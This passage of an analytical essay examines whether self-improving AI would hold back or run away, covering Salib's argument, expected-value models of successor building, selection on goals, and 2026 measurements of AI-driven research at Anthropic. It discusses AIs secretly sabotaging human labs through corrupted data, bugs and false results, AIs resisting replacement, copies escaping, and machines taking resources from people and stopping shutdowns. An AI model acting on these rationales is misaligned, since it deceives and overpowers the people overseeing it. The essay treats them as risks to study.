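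His evidence was that most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. In 2024, he added that GPT-4, then a leading language model, could explain the argument and apply it to AIs building AIs, but did not yet seem very good at machine learning research.

He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide, because they would be intelligent enough to see the danger but not to remove it. People would then have a reasonable chance of solving alignment first, and could give the existing AIs human-friendly goals before any of them improved further.

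The prediction assumes that an AI that understands the risk will act on it. GPT-4 can explain the argument, but that doesn't show that it would act on it, and many people who can explain it still build more capable AI. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving themselves, but this doesn't refute Salib, because their language model never changed and they had little reason to expect a successor with different goals.

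An AI might also improve without understanding itself. One critic imagined a system that tries changes recklessly until one starts to compound. Salib thought lucky accidents would be less reliable than deliberate research. He accepted that people might build narrow AI tools with no awareness of their own goals and use them to improve other AIs, and he called this a serious danger. But he didn't count it as self-improvement because the tools wouldn't be choosing improvement in order to reach a goal, a distinction that offers little comfort to someone worried about a runaway loop.

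Salib also argued that the dangerous orders in the table are less worrying than they look. If AIs were likely to solve alignment before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. The weak point in this argument is that alignment may be easier for an AI than for people. An AI might be able to preserve a simple goal of its own long before anyone could teach an AI everything that people care about.

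### Could AIs agree to hold back?

One cautious AI can't prevent a runaway loop if its rivals go ahead. Salib's argument therefore depended on AIs being able to hold back together. He suggested that they might do this more easily than people, because they could show one another their code, and an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do. There might also be very few AIs capable of self-improvement at first.

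He noted that the race among human developers might be a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by holding back as long as it expects the others to do so too. The same model could apply to AIs. Suppose an AI scores 10 if every AI holds back, 6 if it improves itself whatever the others do, and 0 if it holds back while any rival improves itself. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that all its rivals will hold back is above 60%. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, an AI with two rivals does better by holding back, because there is an 81% chance that both rivals will too. With six rivals, the chance that all of them hold back falls to 53%, and the AI does better by improving itself. These invented scores illustrate why restraint would be easier with fewer AIs, and why it might not last as more AIs became capable of self-improvement.

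People could break the agreement by building better AIs themselves. Salib suggested that the AIs might stop them by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code, damaging their hardware or producing false results to mislead researchers. This could save people from a superintelligence, but AIs with goals of their own would be secretly sabotaging human laboratories, which is hard to call safe. A critic doubted that such an arrangement would be stable and asked what would happen afterwards.

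Competition between human developers makes restraint harder. Gans (2025), in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, modelled funders willing to give up profit for safety. He found that the organisation they formed couldn't minimise the harm from products that profit-seeking firms might release. That result concerns human organisations, but any AI seeking a long pause would have to operate in the same market.

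Salib argued that AIs would have another motive for slowing human research, because people usually stop running old models when better ones arrive. But an AI whose developers are about to replace it also has a motive to build a successor quickly, since it loses little by risking that the successor won't share its goal. One critic said he would accept a similar gamble and create a far more powerful child with only roughly his own values if the alternative was the destruction of everything he cared about.

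### Improvement without a new agent

Many critics of both arguments objected that an AI could improve without putting a successor in charge, much as a person can learn a memory technique without raising a child to take over. It could gather more knowledge, buy more processors or train narrow AIs to work for it. It could also change itself in small steps, test each change and keep backups.

Salib answered that an AI runs the same risk by changing itself as by creating another AI. If a change gives the AI a new goal, the changed AI won't want to restore the backup, because it will judge the old goal by its new one. To stop in time, the AI would have to predict the shift, and he doubted it could without understanding its own inner workings.

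This is a good reply if the changed AI controls the backup. But the old version could stay in charge, run the changed copy in isolation and delete it after the test. Another critic suggested making copies that finish a task, disappear after a short time and never copy themselves. Such copies could do alignment research for their maker. They would have little time to drift, although a sufficiently capable copy might hide a change or escape.

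Faster hardware seems safer still, because the same program can run on it. Salib agreed that this would be relatively low-risk, but thought the improvement would be limited. The AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. Very large increases in speed might also change what the AI wants. His example was a simulated human brain running far faster than the original. The world would seem almost motionless to it, and its priorities might become quite different.

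In discussion, Salib conceded that some improvements carry less risk, but he expected them to be less likely to transform what an AI can do. That may be true of each improvement on its own. But a critic pointed out that safe improvements could make an AI better at checking risky ones, so an AI that took the safe steps first might get well beyond human ability. The plateau would then come at a higher level than Salib predicted, perhaps too high for people to use the pause.

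Whether an AI refuses may also depend on its goal. Critics argued that a simple goal should be easier to pass on than the whole of human morality, so a paperclip maker might improve itself while a human-friendly AI, the safer of the two, held back. A defender of Salib replied that the hard part is reliably giving a successor any chosen goal, and that a goal with 100 requirements might not be much easier to pass on than one with 1,000. Salib's bending example supports this reply, since rewarding even a simple goal can produce a successor that pursues a different one. The critics' point remains strong for a machine that stores its goal as a separate piece of code.

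Some critics objected that people would still have an alignment problem after an AI solved its own, because the AI could then build a superintelligence that shares its goal of making paperclips. Salib's argument is compatible with this, and implies only that people would have some time before it happens. He thought they might waste that time by building superhuman AIs directly, which would probably solve alignment before people did.

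### When is a risky successor worth building?

Contrary to the argument so far, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could still choose to build a successor that might not share that goal. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose an AI has to choose between carrying on alone and handing everything to a successor. The successor keeps the goal with probability *p*. If it does, it makes *k* times as many paperclips as the AI could have made alone; otherwise, it makes none. Building the successor multiplies the expected number of paperclips by *p* × *k*, so the AI builds it whenever *p* × *k* is greater than one.

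If the successor would make ten times as many paperclips, the AI needs only a better than one-in-ten chance that the successor will keep the goal. If it would make a million times as many, one chance in a million is enough to break even. The AI should demand near-certainty only when there is little to gain. For a 5% increase, the chance would have to be above about 95%.

Gans's result is the special case where *p* is zero. His power-seeking offspring makes no paperclips, so no increase in ability can make it worth building. If there is some chance of passing on the goal, a machine that maximises expected paperclips does not need the complete certainty that Gans demands. Salib gave good reasons to think that *p* is less than one, but he would need to show that *p* is less than 1/*k* to establish that such a machine would refuse.

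People have another reason for caution that the paperclip maker lacks. A person who isn't sure how to build a safe AI can wait for others to work it out, because most people want roughly similar things. As one critic of Gans observed, if a paperclip maker doesn't build a superintelligence that wants paperclips, nobody else will.

If *p* is 0.9 and *k* is 10, each step multiplies the expected number of paperclips by nine, so the first AI builds a successor. A successor that has kept the goal faces the same choice and builds another. After seven steps, the line is more likely than not to have lost the goal. After 20 steps, the chance that the goal has survived is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If it has survived, the last machine will make 10^20 times as many paperclips as the first could have made. The average over all outcomes is therefore about 12 billion billion times the original number, even though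 88% of lines end with no paperclips.

Each machine correctly follows its own rule when it builds a successor, but following that rule leads the line to lose its goal in most cases. This weakens the blocking claim, because distrust doesn't prevent the AI from improving. It also means the narrow goal can disappear without any competition between variants, but this process doesn't replace it with care for successors. A machine that has lost the paperclip goal might want staples, cast metal, or almost anything else.

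Keeping some control over its successors would make the AI even more willing to build them. Suppose that *k* is 2 and *p* is 0.4, so the product is 0.8 and the AI refuses. If it could catch half of the disloyal successors in time and carry on alone as before, the expected total would rise to 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.1 times what it would make by itself. It would then build the successor, even though the successor would still probably be disloyal.

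### Limited goals, caution and waiting

The *p* × *k* rule applies only to an AI that values every paperclip equally, however many it already expects to make. An AI that only wanted to be sure of a million paperclips would gain nothing from making ten million. It would reject a successor with a 90% chance of making a million if its own chance were 95%, but accept that successor if its own chance were 50%. So a limited goal can support the blocking claim, but only if the AI is already likely to succeed without help.

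Caution has a similar effect. Suppose an AI values each tenfold increase in paperclips at one more point, so a million paperclips are worth six points, a billion are worth nine, and none are worth zero. With *p* at 0.9 and *k* at 10, an AI that expects to make a million paperclips can have six points for certain or a 90% chance of seven, which is worth 6.3, so it builds the successor. The next two steps are also worthwhile. At a billion paperclips, a 90% chance of ten points is worth the same as the nine it can have for certain, so the AI gains nothing by continuing, and after one more step it would refuse.

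This AI would improve for three steps and then level off, with a 73% chance of still having its goal. That resembles Salib's plateau, although it would not necessarily be near human ability. Digitopoly's requirement of 100% certainty is fully justified only for an AI that regards losing all its paperclips as infinitely bad and so would never accept any risk.

Even an AI that counts every paperclip equally has a reason to delay if it can use the time to make its successors more reliable. If a year of research would raise *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 for a single step, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of being destroyed or replaced during that year is below about 9%. If the research would help with all 20 steps, it would raise the goal's chance of surviving them from 12% to 82%, and the AI should wait unless the chance of being destroyed or replaced is above about 85%.

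This may be the best version of Salib's case, because the delay itself matters very little to an AI with a cosmic future ahead of it. The AI would pause because it expected better odds later, even though building a successor immediately would be a good bet. How long it paused would depend on how quickly its research made successors more reliable and how soon people or rivals might stop it. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down within days would have little reason to wait.

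The pause would end once further research no longer improved the odds enough to justify the danger of waiting. By then, each successor would be more likely to share its maker's goal. The caution that delays the runaway loop would therefore also make the paperclip goal more likely to survive it. This supports the blocking claim for a while but weakens the displacement claim.

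## If the narrow goal is lost, does the runaway loop stop?

If the displacement claim is true, hardly any machine will still want paperclips after a long competition. The ancestors of the remaining machines evidently didn't refuse to build successors. For the blocking claim also to hold, the remaining machines would have to stop making their successors more capable. Whether they stop depends mostly on whether more capable machines leave more successors, and on how quickly rivals can copy an improvement.

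### Copying or improving

A machine that spends all its time building successors has no time to work out how to build better ones. In an invented example, a machine that only copies itself leaves two successors and then wears out. If it spends a tenth of its effort on research, it leaves 1.8 successors, but its descendants get 2% faster at building each round. If it spends half its effort on research, it leaves one successor, and its descendants get 10% faster each round.

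| Share of effort spent on research | Machines after 10 rounds | Machines after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| A tenth | about 870 | about 5.5 million |
| Half | about 73 | about 73 million |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Pure copying wins only if the contest is short. So the trade-off between copying and improving doesn't stop the loop by itself, as long as research eventually leads to faster growth and the competition lasts long enough.

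The table assumes that each line keeps its discoveries to itself. If rivals could copy every new design at once, a line that did no research would leave 2 successors for every 1.8 that the inventors left. Starting from equal numbers, it would outnumber them eight to one after 20 rounds. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* suggested that programs might steal useful mechanisms from competitors much more reliably than DNA allows. This is probably the best reason to expect a slowdown. The copiers would depend on the inventors, much as the parasites in Tierra depended on full-length neighbours, and would find fewer new designs to steal as inventors became rare.

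But selection favours research again if the inventors have even a short head start. If the thieves always use designs six rounds old, they leave about 1.78 successors for every 1.8 the inventors leave.

Fighting between rival lines would also take effort away from research, and a war that destroyed factories and records could set the loop back. However, the side with better weapons is more likely to win, and designing weapons takes research, so fighting might slow some kinds of improvement and speed up others.

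A runaway loop needs only one line of machines that keeps improving, even if almost all other machines are simple copiers. The same commenter's comparison with ants raises the possibility that small, fast copiers would beat capable machines. The copiers might well be more numerous, but bacteria vastly outnumber people, and that hasn't stopped people from building computers. To stop the loop, the copiers would have to take the hardware or energy that the improving line needs, which would be easiest while that line was still weak.

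### Does selection favour intelligence itself?

The essay, posted in April 2026, makes the most direct case that the loop would continue. It draws heavily on the philosopher Nick Land, who rejects the usual view that self-preservation, resources and intelligence are only means to some arbitrary final goal. In the essay's account of Land, agents under selection come to pursue these means as ends, and the strongest of these ends is intelligence, because it improves every other means. Land expects such minds to use their intelligence to become more intelligent, not to discover morality.

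The essay adds that intelligence helps an animal in almost any environment, while a claw helps in only one kind. A paperclip maker would have to restate its goal in terms of new physics, guard it against change, and keep wanting paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training.

The author concedes that a paperclip maker could do science and hoard computing power only for the sake of paperclips. But to keep doing this, its goal would have to survive every later upheaval in how the machine understands itself and the world.

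People are the essay's main example of goals that broaden. Evolution gave them a drive to explore the next valley and a desire for status, and they went on to build rockets and study abstract mathematics. This is weak evidence about a paperclip maker, because people never set out to preserve evolution's goals and can't easily rewrite their own drives. People also still like sugar, as the essay concedes, so not all of their evolved drives have broadened.

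The essay doesn't estimate how much a fixed goal would slow a machine down. A patient paperclip maker could leave its concept of a paperclip alone until it was ready to make paperclips, so it might need very little translation during the race. Wanting intelligence for its own sake could also be a disadvantage. In the example above, the line that did nothing but research died out. A machine devoted to intelligence might keep studying when it would do better to copy itself, hide or defend its territory. It would also have to decide what "intelligence" means as its ideas change, just as the paperclip maker must with "paperclip".

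Selection therefore seems to favour machines that improve themselves when doing so helps them compete, whatever their goals. That is enough to keep the loop going, but it doesn't show Land's stronger conclusion that intelligence becomes the final goal.

The author regards a singleton as the strongest objection. A machine with a simple goal might need to win only once, and could then prevent any rival from arising. The author replies that the machine would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats it couldn't fully model. This is a good argument that a singleton would have to stay intelligent, but it doesn't show that the singleton would lose its goal, because a paperclip maker would do all these things to protect its paperclips. The author accepts that the essay's view is much less comforting if a singleton can lock in its goal before selection acts.

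To their credit, the author lists what would count against the argument:

- More capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
- Self-modifying systems protect whatever goals they inherit, without drifting towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that pursue intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
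- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
- A singleton locks in a simple goal before selection can act.

The stock-trading experiments offer a little evidence on this question. When models drifted from their assigned goal, they drifted towards a competing goal or what they had been doing before, and showed no particular tendency to seek intelligence. But those goals came from prompts, not training, and the models never modified themselves. By the time anyone could observe a singleton, the answer would be of little use.

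### Losing the goal would not make people safe

An AI that no longer wants to make paperclips still needs metal, electricity and computers to run on. If it cares for its successors instead, it has much the same reasons as a paperclip maker to take resources from people. It also has a reason to stop people from interfering, because switching off a data centre may shut down its successors or the factory that builds them.

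Machines that care for their successors could even be harder to live with than some machines with narrow goals. If each generation wants the next to flourish, they have no obvious point at which to stop expanding, whereas a machine that wanted only a million paperclips might eventually finish making them and have little use for anything more.

Selection would also act on any restraint the machines showed towards people. If two kinds of machine started out equally common, but one left farmland and power stations alone and had 1% fewer successors each round as a result, only one machine in a hundred would be the restrained kind after about 457 rounds. Consideration for people would disappear for the same reason as the paperclip goal, unless people or other machines punished those that took too much.

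The essay's author thinks a real superintelligence might be dangerous and completely indifferent to whether people survive, and told a commenter that peaceful coexistence was not likely. The author expects most of the near-term danger to come from less reflective systems with access to automated laboratories, money and hacking tools.

Displacement of the narrow goal would help people most if the machines soon began copying themselves instead of improving themselves. People would then face something like a computer virus, which can do great damage but doesn't get better at strategy every year. Human engineers could improve their defences while the machines stayed much the same. But the slowdown would have to come before the machines could overpower people, and selection doesn't guarantee that.

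### The loop that companies run

AI already helps to build better AI, but the companies that develop it decide whether this continues. The displacement and blocking claims have little bearing on their decisions. Developers could keep using a model whose goals had drifted as long as its work was useful, and they could retrain or replace one that preferred not to help build its successor.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much its AI model Claude contributes to the company's AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

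Claude also did much of the measuring. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and that Claude studied how staff carried them out. A separate copy of Claude then rated how automated each kind of task was, though people might have given different ratings.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26% had taken 26% of everyone's time, and Claude now did it instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Research would speed up more if working with AI also made the rest faster, but human attention limits this too. The Decoder describes human code review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The company's AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business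 Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises an August risk report in which Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the research was twice as fast as it would be without AI.

A newer estimate from November is higher. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models) hadn't caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

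The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI added about 0.7, and the pace without it would be roughly 1.2. On these figures, progress is about 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it, still less than double.

The estimate is also fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the period before the acceleration may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily judge METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

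Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

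### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Research can double in speed without becoming a runaway loop, because the faster pace might depend on people adding more chips and researchers every year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask under what conditions progress would keep accelerating even if those inputs stopped growing.

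In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that produces the next algorithms. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. On their rough estimates, once algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, keeping up the pace takes about 2.7 times as much research effort. The same efficiency gain adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. So each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

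Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025, when evidence that AI made engineers more productive was inconclusive, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues thought the engineers were very likely overestimating, so the true figure may be lower, but they also expected it to rise as models improved.

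It may have risen already. In informal polls that METR saw, staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Individual productivity gains don't translate directly into company-wide gains, partly because research also needs computing power, which faster engineers don't provide.

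A loop can also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing power for that process to almost nothing, training would still use half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also consider the possibility that AI improves much more at optimising algorithms than at other work.

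Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve, because adding agents and computing power increases waste and repetition. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), however, presents a simulation in which fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Its model includes a second loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research.

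The evidence doesn't yet favour either forecast decisively. Two of the researchers behind the 15% estimate wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their calculation was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, though Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in this conclusion. None of these calculations includes the AI's goals. The loop could speed up even after every model had lost its narrow goal, and it could also slow to a stop without any model losing it.

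### Keeping people in the loop

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) argues that developers should aim for AI that does research with people instead of AI that improves itself alone, an approach it calls co-improvement. Developers would train and test AI on collaborative skills, such as choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors, and people would become better researchers too. Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, expect co-improvement to be faster than autonomous self-improvement because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer because people could steer the research at every step.

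Their proposal wouldn't stop the loop. They expect it to lead eventually to a superintelligence that can improve itself, but with more opportunities to correct course along the way. People would continue to choose which systems have successors.

However, co-improvement may not remain the faster option. Anthropic's agents already spend most of their session time waiting for people, so a company that removed some of those pauses could gain an advantage. While people still contribute something that AI can't, the pauses may be worthwhile for the quality of the research alone. Once AI can do the work without people, human oversight will slow a company down, just as checking successors slows a careful paperclip maker. Companies would then keep it only if they valued safety enough to accept the delay, or if customers and governments insisted on it.
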